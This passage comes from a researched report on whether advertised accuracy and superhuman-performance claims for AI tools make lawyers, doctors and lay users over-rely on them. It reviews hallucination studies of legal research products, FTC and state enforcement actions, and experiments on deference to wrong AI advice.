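A lawyer reading a complete answer faces a higher risk of hallucination than the "hallucinated" column shows, because the column's percentages are shares of all answers, including incomplete ones she can already set aside. When incomplete answers are excluded, about a fifth of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, and nearly half of those from the other two products.

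Only 22 questions rested on a false premise, and accuracy was highest on those, so trick questions don't explain these results. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, which probably hurt Westlaw's product most because it wrote the longest answers. But some of its mistakes were elementary. In one answer it stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

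LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. When the team asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. Such links make answers easier to check, but a lawyer can catch this kind of error only by reading the case. A lawyer who thinks "hallucination-free" means that the case is accurately described, as well as real, may not open the link. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had encountered the same problem in both companies' products, which often cited real cases that did not support the stated principle.

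These error rates apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation soon afterwards, which Magesh and colleagues did not test. Critics can make the same mistake as sellers. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) still cited the one-in-six error rate in the present tense more than two years later. Their own experiment tested eight research systems, not commercial products. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the model, the search method and the body of law.

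*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) put 1,647 yes/no questions about state unemployment insurance law to the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across US states. Westlaw advertised "current and thorough findings", but its tool was right on only 58% of the questions. When it reported that a state had a certain provision, it was wrong half the time, so a lawyer would have had most reason to question its "yes" answers. Lexis+ AI was right on 64% of the questions but found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key, so a lawyer would have had most reason to question its "no" answers.

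Federal lawyers spent more than six months compiling the answer key but missed at least 135 provisions. Some of the researchers had helped build a rival tool, and they fully corrected the key only for that tool, which raised its score from 83% to 92%. The same correction would probably have helped Westlaw much less, since only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right in a partial check.

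Settings also affected the results. On a subset of 24 questions, half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all of them, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A score may therefore mislead even a lawyer who has the tested version but uses it differently from the testers.

### Enforcement in the United States

DoNotPay sold consumers a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer", which it said would draft "ironclad" contracts and demand letters, according to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Workado had overstated a test result, but the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. The final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who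 had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also banned the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. DoNotPay did not admit liability. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that a spokesperson said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers and discontinued services.

In 2025, the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and email its customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must also post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. This requirement could help users most, since the description could show them that a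 test covered only academic text.

The third case involved a product for professionals. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas announced a settlement with the company in September 2024, in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The attorney general's office considered the rate "likely inaccurate". According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces agreed to explain what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Healthcare Dive reports that the settlement was not financial. The company denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate.

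Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate was per summary, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it was per sentence, the number could be many times higher. To decide how carefully to check a summary, a doctor would also need to know which errors Pieces counted as severe.

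None of these cases shows that a professional deferred to a system because of a claim. Regulators had to address whether the claims were false, misleading or unsupported, and didn't have to measure how users behaved. DoNotPay's customers were consumers, and a nurse using Pieces' software may never have seen the advertised rate. Even a professional's failure to check a heavily marketed product's output is weak evidence that the marketing caused it. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The author may have believed the marketing, but may also have been short of time.

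In December 2025 the FTC set aside one of its AI orders, a settlement with Rytr, whose writing assistant could help users produce fake product reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that a White House plan had told the agency to review all its final orders for undue burdens on AI. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, so its reversal doesn't weaken the case against false accuracy claims. The FTC was still challenging such claims in August 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

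The FTC's 2026 settlements, however, are less directly relevant to doctors and lawyers. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes the case against Growth Cave, which concerned deceptive marketing of a business opportunity. CFO Dive reports that the case against Air AI concerned promises to entrepreneurs about growth, earnings and refunds.

### Claims that are true but incomplete

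Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure was wrong for the text its customers submitted. Many other claims are harder to challenge because they are true but incomplete. For example, AI products outscored one firm's lawyers on about 200 research questions, and Lexis's links generally lead to real documents. American law can treat a half-truth as deceptive, but the regulator has to show that it would mislead reasonable members of the intended audience, which may be harder when the audience is lawyers.

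In 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulator, examined an "AI-powered" baby monitor. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* reports that NAD accepted the general label because the monitor contained an AI chip, even though internal testing showed limited accuracy. A parent could easily take the label to mean that the monitor was reliable.

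According to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, NAD has also reviewed SafelyYou's claim that its system for care homes detects falls "with over 99% accuracy". Such a figure can be true but of little use to staff deciding whether to look in on a resident, who need to know what share of falls the system catches. If falls are rare and the calculation includes all the hours in which nobody fell, a system that never reported a fall could exceed 99%.

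Regulators don't always require sellers to warn users about possible errors. A member of the public asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn users that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The agency declined, reasoning that a ban on misleading and unsupported claims was enough to prevent a repeat. Under such a ban, a seller could still publish a well-supported average performance figure without saying where the system fails, unless the omission made the claim misleading.

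Italy's competition authority objected that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told users too little about the risk of false answers, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice. In April 2026 the authority announced that DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the Nova AI chatbot had agreed to inform users better, according to Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on 'hallucination' risks* (2026). It closed the cases without finding an infringement. Better warnings may remind users to check, but a general warning applies equally to every answer, so professionals still have to work out which answers are most likely to be wrong.

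In *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority recommends that sellers avoid implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist while researchers are still gathering evidence.

### How buyers use benchmark scores

Some people who choose AI systems discount the advertised scores. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in AI research, product development or policy. The interviewees used benchmarks mainly to compare one model with another. A low score could rule a model out, but outside academic research a high score was rarely enough to decide the choice. One software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. Another participant, who studied medical applications, said that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models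 performed in clinical settings.

Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations created by their measured accuracy. Such experience would give buyers good reason to run their own tests. Several interviewees had done so or had built benchmarks for their own uses.

These interviews are weaker evidence about how hospitals and law firms buy AI. Of the 19 people interviewed, one was a nurse, none was listed as a practising doctor or lawyer, and most built or studied AI systems for a living. Buyers with less technical knowledge may give a high score more weight. Even where a hospital's buyers test a product carefully, the doctors who later use it may hear only that it outperforms experts.

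## Do people follow a system more when they are told it performs better?

People tend to follow a system more after hearing that it performs well, but the effect is modest and depends on how high the claimed performance is and how good people think they are at the task. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change what participants hear about a system but keep its outputs the same. Most of the participants were lay people who judged speed dates, loan applications or photographs of faces, and they lost at most a small bonus for a wrong answer.

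### Stated accuracy and speed dates

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could switch to it. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy. Each of the others was told that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test, and saw that figure again with every answer.

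All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They used 40 dates on which the models gave the same answers, so everybody saw identical advice, which was right 80% of the time. The model that had scored 95% in its test was much less reliable on these dates.

For the first 20 dates, when participants had no feedback, those who had read that the model was right 90% or 95% of the time followed it more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or nothing. Within each of these two sets of groups, nearly all the differences were too small to detect. Participants who had read 70% followed the model about as often as those who had read nothing.

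The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants in how often they switched (eta squared = 0.061). Most of the rest came from differences between the people. The stated accuracy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how often they agreed with the model (eta squared = 0.036). *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the result as a rise in agreement from about 75% of decisions to 80%, or one extra decision in line with the model over 20 dates.

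Halfway through, participants saw their own score so far and the model's score of 80%. Afterwards the effect of stated accuracy on switching was still statistically significant, but eta squared had fallen to 0.014, less than a quarter of its earlier size. The remaining differences were mostly between people told the model was 60% accurate and people told it was 90% or 95% accurate. These original results contradict He and colleagues, who write that feedback "canceled out" the effect.

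Two follow-ups tested whether the effect holds at other levels of observed accuracy. In one, 757 new participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and it then got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Before feedback, being told 90% rather than 60% increased switching in both groups. After feedback, it still increased switching among people who had seen a perfect record, but had no significant effect among those who had seen 55%.

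The other follow-up, with 1,042 people, used claimed accuracies that were further apart, at 50% and 90%. This time the claim still had an effect after feedback, even when the model had been right on only 55% of the dates. Poor results therefore weaken the effect of a claim, but if the claims differ enough, the effect can persist for at least another 20 predictions.

These experiments show that people defer more when they are told a high accuracy figure, but not that they defer too much. In the main experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 dates, so nearly everybody would have gained by following the model more. The 95% figure was 15 points too high for these dates, but the extra deference it produced was still useful. Deferring more to the model that was right 55% of the time would have hurt anyone who was more accurate than that.

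Half the participants in the main experiment earned a bonus of ten cents for every correct answer, up to $4, on top of a $1.50 fee. The bonus made no detectable difference. Yin and colleagues point out that much higher stakes might, and that their results may not apply to doctors making life-or-death decisions.

### Claims without a percentage

Sellers often describe a system as expert, or as better than people, without giving its accuracy. Hou and Jung (2021) tested such descriptions on Mechanical Turk workers in *Who is the Expert?*. The workers made estimates between 0 and 100, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw an adviser's suggestion and could revise their answer. The suggestion was always the worker's own estimate moved up or down by 6 to 9 points, no matter which adviser it was attributed to. Hou and Jung measured how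 far workers moved towards the suggestion, from 0% for keeping their own answer to 100% for adopting it.

The first experiment compared advice from an "artificial intelligence system" with advice from a fellow worker. Both had scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. People moved their answers 57% of the way towards the AI system's advice and 45% towards the worker's. The second experiment replaced the worker with a group of experts with years of experience, and the AI system with an algorithm that combined several workers' earlier answers. The preference reversed, and people moved 58% of the way towards the experts' advice and 45% towards the algorithm's.

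A third experiment compared six descriptions.

| Adviser | Description | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Years of experience | 69% |
| AI system | Scored higher than most participants | 61% |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% |
| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 51% |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% |
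| Fellow worker | Scored higher than most participants | 41% |

Saying that an AI system "scored higher than most participants" is a small claim of superhuman performance, and it seems to have had little effect. The system with this record was only slightly more influential than a computer with no record, and the difference could easily be chance. A fellow worker with the same record was no more influential than a random person. The description made a clear difference only among the human advisers, where experts were far more influential than either the fellow worker or the random person.

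This is weak evidence that such claims don't work, however, because the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Hou and Jung kept only 129 of the 408 people they recruited, and each of those saw only two of the six advisers. They also excluded most participants in their earlier experiments, leaving 47 and 36, because many failed attention checks or seemed to move the sliders at random. The suggestions were designed to be neither right nor wrong, so the results can't show whether people relied on them too much, only how much the suggestions influenced them.

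The reversal still matters for research on whether people prefer advice from machines or from humans. In the first two experiments, ratings of how expert each adviser seemed statistically accounted for the whole preference. People may therefore appear to resist machines when a study compares "an algorithm" with "a physician", but to prefer them when it compares the algorithm with "another participant".

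Hou and Jung also describe an earlier experiment by Bigman and Gray that comes closer to testing a claim of superhuman performance in medicine. In most of Bigman and Gray's nine studies of moral decisions, people preferred a human to a computer, but they preferred a medical computer with a 95% success rate to a doctor with a 75% success rate. Those studies measured attitudes about who should decide, which may not predict whether someone changes a particular answer.

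### When users hear nothing about performance

Users already have expectations of AI, even when they aren't given a performance figure. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 Americans transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them.

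The guesses came from a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers picked sets of five transcripts on which it was right once, twice or three times, so its guesses were 20%, 40% or 60% accurate. About half the participants learned the accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| Adviser's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Transcripts on which they switched | Final accuracy | Change from their own guesses |
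|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | About 0 |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | +10 points |

(The switching figures are shares of all transcripts, including those on which participant and system agreed from the start, so they are lower than the switch fraction would be.)

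Participants who didn't know the accuracy switched about equally often whichever adviser they had. They expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts out of five. Knowing the true figure made them switch less when it was 20% or 40%, but made no significant difference when it was 60%, about what they had expected. A claim probably has most effect when it differs from what users already believe. If people now expect more of AI than they did in 2024, claims of high accuracy would likely influence them less than they did then, and admissions of low accuracy would influence them more.

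Participants expected the system to be 60% accurate, which was close to its real average of 56%. This expectation misled them only because the researchers had picked transcripts on which the system did badly. When the adviser was only 20% accurate on the selected transcripts, uninformed participants deferred to it more than that accuracy justified and ended up less accurate than they had been without it.

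Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented this loss, but their evidence is mixed. With the 20% adviser, the informed and uninformed groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 25% and 26%. The informed group avoided a decline partly because it was about six points less accurate than the uninformed group before anyone saw advice. The evidence for disclosure is stronger with the 40% adviser, where informed participants finished at 44% and uninformed ones at 38%.

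### A claim of 75% that changed nothing

A study by He and colleagues found no effect of stated accuracy. They asked 281 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, to approve or reject ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then saw a system's advice and made a final decision. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure and that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid.

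The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they agreed with the system or switched to its answer. Final accuracy was 54% among people given the advice alone, 55% among those also given the stated figure, and 48% among those who read a comparison as well. One participant remarked that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time, so the comparisons may have made the system sound riskier than the number alone did.

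People followed this system too little. It was right on seven of the ten applications, while 20 people who did the task without advice in a pilot study were right 43% of the time. If the system's errors were independent of people's, it would have been right in about three quarters of its disagreements with participants, but they switched to its answer in only about 40% of them. Participants averaged 52% accuracy and would have reached 70% by following every piece of advice.

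As He and colleagues point out, this result conflicts less with the speed-dating experiments than it seems to, because a stated accuracy of 70% had no clear effect in those experiments either. They chose 75% for their own study partly to avoid figures so high that participants would follow the system almost automatically.

He and colleagues also recruited only enough people, 281, to detect a moderate effect, about as large as the one Yin and colleagues found on switching before feedback. That effect came almost entirely from the groups told the system was 90% or 95% accurate. A claim of 75% would probably have a much smaller effect, and 281 people could easily be too few to detect it.

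A further study by He and colleagues, with 248 people, tested whether some comparisons worked better than others and found no difference in reliance between them. Every participant read the 75% figure, so the study can't show whether the figure itself affected reliance.

### Overconfidence can offset a strong claim

He and colleagues suspect that their participants overestimated their own skill with loans. They didn't measure this, but it would explain why people don't follow a system more when told it is 75% accurate, but do when told it is 90% accurate.

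Suppose a woman is right on 60% of yes/no cases but believes she is right on 80%. She reads that a system is right on 75% and believes it. If she assumes that her errors and the system's are independent, she will expect the system to be right in only 43% of their disagreements, so she will keep her own answers. Given her true accuracy, the system would be right in 67% of them. If the stated figure were 90%, she would expect the system to be right in 69% of disagreements and would switch. On this account, a performance claim that someone believes changes their behaviour only when the stated accuracy exceeds their estimate of their own.

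In the lie-detection experiment, when the adviser was right 60% of the time, participants were on average about 60% sure of their own guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. They therefore thought they were about as accurate as the adviser, although it was far more accurate. The surer they were of a guess, the less likely they were to switch. Even participants who knew the adviser's accuracy got only 46% of their final answers right, although they could have reached 60% by always following it.

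Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated overconfidence in oneself from distrust of AI. Their online participants judged whether factual statements were true, using an AI system's estimate of the probability. When the system was confident, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They gave its estimates roughly the right weight but relied far too much on their own impressions. Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of underreliance to too little confidence in AI.

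Agarwal and colleagues didn't vary what participants heard about the system's overall quality, so their experiment can't show what effect a superhuman claim would have had. But their results suggest that the right remedy would have been to teach participants how unreliable they were themselves, rather than to praise the system, whose quality they already judged about accurately.

A claim that a system is superhuman is also a claim about people, so it could in principle make users less overconfident. But a user can easily decide that the comparison doesn't apply to her. A specialist who hears that a system beats doctors may assume, sometimes correctly, that she is better than the doctors in the test.

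This was less likely with the feedback in the speed-dating experiment, because it compared the model with the participant's own score. After the feedback, people in all ten groups agreed with the model more often, including those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80%. If they had mainly been comparing the model with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues think it more likely that they compared it with themselves. However, among people who had been told 90% and then saw the model score 55%, even those who had done worse than the model didn't follow it significantly more.

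People may also check less because a system seems sure, yet still underrely on it by sticking to their own first impressions. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put less effort into judging a statement when the system was confident about it, although this made their own judgments only slightly less precise.

### Trust ratings and wrong advice

A claim can change how much people say they trust a system, how often they follow it, and how often they follow it when it is wrong, but these effects don't always occur together. In the speed-dating experiments, trust ratings rose and fell with behaviour, and stated accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings before feedback and under 1% afterwards. In the loan experiment, people who were familiar with the comparison they read said they understood the system better, but they didn't rely on it more. An increase in reported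 trust is therefore weak evidence that a claim makes people less willing to override a system.

Following a system more often doesn't establish overreliance either, and Yin and colleagues measured only how often people followed the model. In a separate analysis, He and colleagues looked at cases where the participant's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. The 75% figure made no significant difference to how often these participants kept their answer.

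*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether claiming high accuracy makes people over-rely on an AI system. The researchers showed 94 people, recruited at German universities, 192 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same man. Participants judged a quarter of the pairs without help. For the rest, they saw an AI system's answer under a label that gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The labels supposedly described three systems, but all the answers came from the same one, which was right about 93% of the time.

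Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three labels, and it was highest when the label gave no figure for the system's accuracy. Participants did better with advice than without it, although the improvement under the 70% label was just short of statistical significance.

When the system was wrong, participants did worse than they did on average without advice. This looks like overreliance, though the pairs it got wrong may also have been harder for people. The label seems to have had a small effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a right answer despite wrong advice were about 1.4 times as high under the 70% label as under the 95% label, and about 1.5 times as high when the accuracy was unknown. When the advice was right, the odds of a right answer were about 17% lower under the 70% label than under the 95% label.

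We would expect this pattern if a high figure made people accept more of the system's verdicts, right or wrong. The evidence for it is thin. The system was wrong on only 14 pairs, so each participant saw three or four wrong verdicts under each label. The label's influence differed significantly between right and wrong advice, but no direct comparison between labels was significant.

Even if the pattern is real, the high claim was not necessarily harmful in this experiment. The system was right on 178 pairs, nearly 13 times as many as it got wrong, so a small gain when it was right could outweigh a larger loss when it was wrong. The 95% label was also nearly true, and the same claim would do more damage in a setting where the system was much less reliable.

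## Do professionals respond to such claims?

Professionals often follow wrong advice from AI systems, but there is little evidence that claims of superhuman performance make them do so more often. No one appears to have published an experiment that compares how often professionals override a system's wrong outputs when one group is told that the system beats experts and another is told nothing. The evidence is therefore indirect. A few experiments vary something close to such a claim, and many more show professionals following wrong advice but do not vary what they were told about the system.

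One experiment used this exact claim, but on patients. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Americans chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic. Some read that, according to their own doctor, studies had proved the AI more accurate than even specialist physicians. This raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by a factor of about 1.5, or roughly ten percentage points, since respondents were nearly evenly split overall. But the patients were choosing who should diagnose them, whereas a doctor using an AI system also has her own reading of the case.

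*AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test* summarises a similar experiment, in which Colaiacovo and Koning showed 199 founders of North American technology startups either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI handles customer service. The optimistic version raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their stated willingness to leave the work to AI alone by about 4. The founders never saw an AI output that they could override.

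*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the nearest test with doctors. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic-light colour from three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A benchmark figure therefore doesn't necessarily make doctors less critical, but the traffic light indicated which recommendations to doubt and could have outweighed any harm from the figure.

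*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of clinicians, cites one with 35 participants grading brain tumours, in which seeing a system's performance figures increased trust in it. But the lay experiments showed that greater trust doesn't always lead people to follow a system more.

### Videos about the strengths and limits of AI

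The closest study of what professionals hear about AI and how they respond to wrong outputs is a pilot by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. In the pilot, 92 radiologists, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, read the same 15 mammograms online. They scored each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, so each radiologist made 30 decisions, for a total of 2,760.

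A button showed the radiologists a score for each breast, which they believed came from a real AI system. The researchers had written the scores themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong, four too high and four too low, mostly by one point.

The pilot contained two experiments. In one, the scores came with no explanation, a heatmap of suspicious areas, or a heatmap and a chart of the features that supposedly mattered. In the other, everybody got the full explanations, but the introductory video varied. In each version, authorities presented facts about medical AI. One group's video covered how effective and promising AI is for diagnosis, another's covered its pitfalls, and a third's covered both. A control group saw no video.

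Radiologists made the right decision 78% of the time when the system's suggestion was right, but only 28% of the time when it was wrong. Difficult images can't fully explain the gap, because the radiologists' errors tended to go in the same direction as the system's. When a suggestion was too low, 73% of their scores were too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly among the four video groups or the three explanation groups.

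The pilot was too small to rule out a modest effect of the videos. Its 92 radiologists were in seven groups of about 13, and each group made about 104 decisions on wrong suggestions. Even if we treat those decisions as independent, two groups would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the speed-dating experiments with lay people, a high stated accuracy raised agreement by only about five points. Detecting a difference of that size would have required about 165 radiologists in each group.

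Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues may also have missed an effect because of how they measured errors. When they compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, they reported average errors of 0.05 and 0.06 points. But more than a third of all decisions were wrong by at least one point, so the averages can be this small only if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. The AI's wrong suggestions were also balanced between too high and too low, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have an average error of zero, the same as one who never made a mistake. If the researchers compared the video groups in this way, they could have missed even a large difference in overreliance.

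The videos were also about medical AI in general, so a radiologist could decide that AI is promising and still have no opinion about the system she uses. A claim that this system beats radiologists would give her a more direct reason to prefer its score to her own.

The positive video may have made radiologists less likely to give a lower score after looking at a correct suggestion. Radiologists who had not seen the video made 96% of these decisions, when we would expect about 86% if the groups were equal in size and the video had no effect. This evidence is weak because it comes from an exploratory analysis of many patterns, and a few radiologists could account for the difference.

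The control group may not have been neutral either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports other experiments with physicians, points out that people who hear nothing about a system's validation probably assume it has been validated. If the radiologists who saw no video already thought well of the system, a positive video could not have raised opinions of it much further.

The radiologists in this study would have been right more often if they had always deferred to the suggestions. The suggestions were right 73% of the time, while the radiologists, who could see them, were right 64% of the time. When the radiologists departed from a suggestion, they were right only 30% of the time. They might have performed better on hospital monitors, which are sharper than the screens they used at home or at work.

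### Wrong advice without a claim

Other experiments show that professionals follow wrong advice, but they don't vary what the professionals are told about the system. The best known is *Automation bias in mammography* by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which involved some of the same researchers as the video study. In it, 27 radiologists scored mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Sánchez (2026) reviews the results for three levels of experience in *Augmentation or erosion?*

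| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment began with a run of correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system before it failed. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, but this compares different mammograms. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, and we don't know how well the same radiologists would have read them without any suggestions.

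Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came closer to testing how professionals respond to such a claim, because they varied the apparent source of the advice. Each of 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, with advice that was right on six and wrong on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but it was presented as coming from an AI system in half the experiment and from an experienced radiologist in the other half.

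The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label didn't significantly affect their diagnoses or those of the other doctors. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both groups, whatever its label. A doctor may therefore speak sceptically about AI and still accept its wrong advice as readily as a colleague's.

The label "AI" is not a claim of superhuman performance, and the comparison was with an experienced radiologist, whose advice most doctors would respect. A claim that the system outperforms such radiologists might have had a different effect. Opinions of AI advice also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment in which all the advice was correct, physicians rated the advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from AI.

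Gaube and colleagues emphasise how much individual doctors differed. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% gave the right one both times. But about 25% would be expected in each group even if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, so two X-rays are too few to show that some radiologists are reliably gullible and others reliably critical.

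Language models have produced similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did. The suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other.

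The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3% for doctors with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% for those with the correct ones. It attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to ChatGPT. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from flawed suggestions lowering scores and how much from correct ones raising them. AI-Rx also writes that the brain wants to trust a machine "once you've been told it's trustworthy". That may be true, but the trial didn't test it, because the two groups differed only in the quality of the suggestions.

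*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people evaluating tutoring, did include a group without AI advice. Participants who received wrong AI suggestions made the wrong decision more often than those who answered the same questions without suggestions. Adding the AI's written reasoning made this worse, while highlighting the relevant words in the text had no clear effect. This is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it also doesn't show whether a claim about the AI's performance would increase that harm.

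Professionals don't always reject an output they suspect is wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject 21 recommendations each. The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones, compared with about 84% of the right ones. The study relied on participants to report their own professions, and the recommendations were wrong more often than right, which would be unusual for a system in clinical use.

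### When professionals rely too little

Other professionals have been more resistant. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied little on the AI system's advice. Jackson and colleagues add that the dermatologists agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and that those with more trust in technology agreed with the system more.

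In most of the studies in that review, clinicians who started with a better opinion of AI tended to accept more of its recommendations. A claim of superhuman performance might therefore make them defer more if it improved their opinion. But the link between opinion and acceptance could also arise because doctors who have worked with good systems think well of AI and have learned to accept its advice. The video study tried to change attitudes directly and found no effect on decisions, though for the reasons above it could easily have missed one.

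*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* is an exception to the usual pattern. In this experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each read 16 patient cases and chose doses of two drugs for each patient. Seeing an AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses they chose, but their attitudes to AI did not predict how much. Doctors who think poorly of AI may still be influenced by its suggestions.

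Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which experienced primary care physicians remained as accurate as before even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred more to the wrong advice. The physicians' results suggest that the large falls in accuracy in the mammography experiments don't occur in every task.

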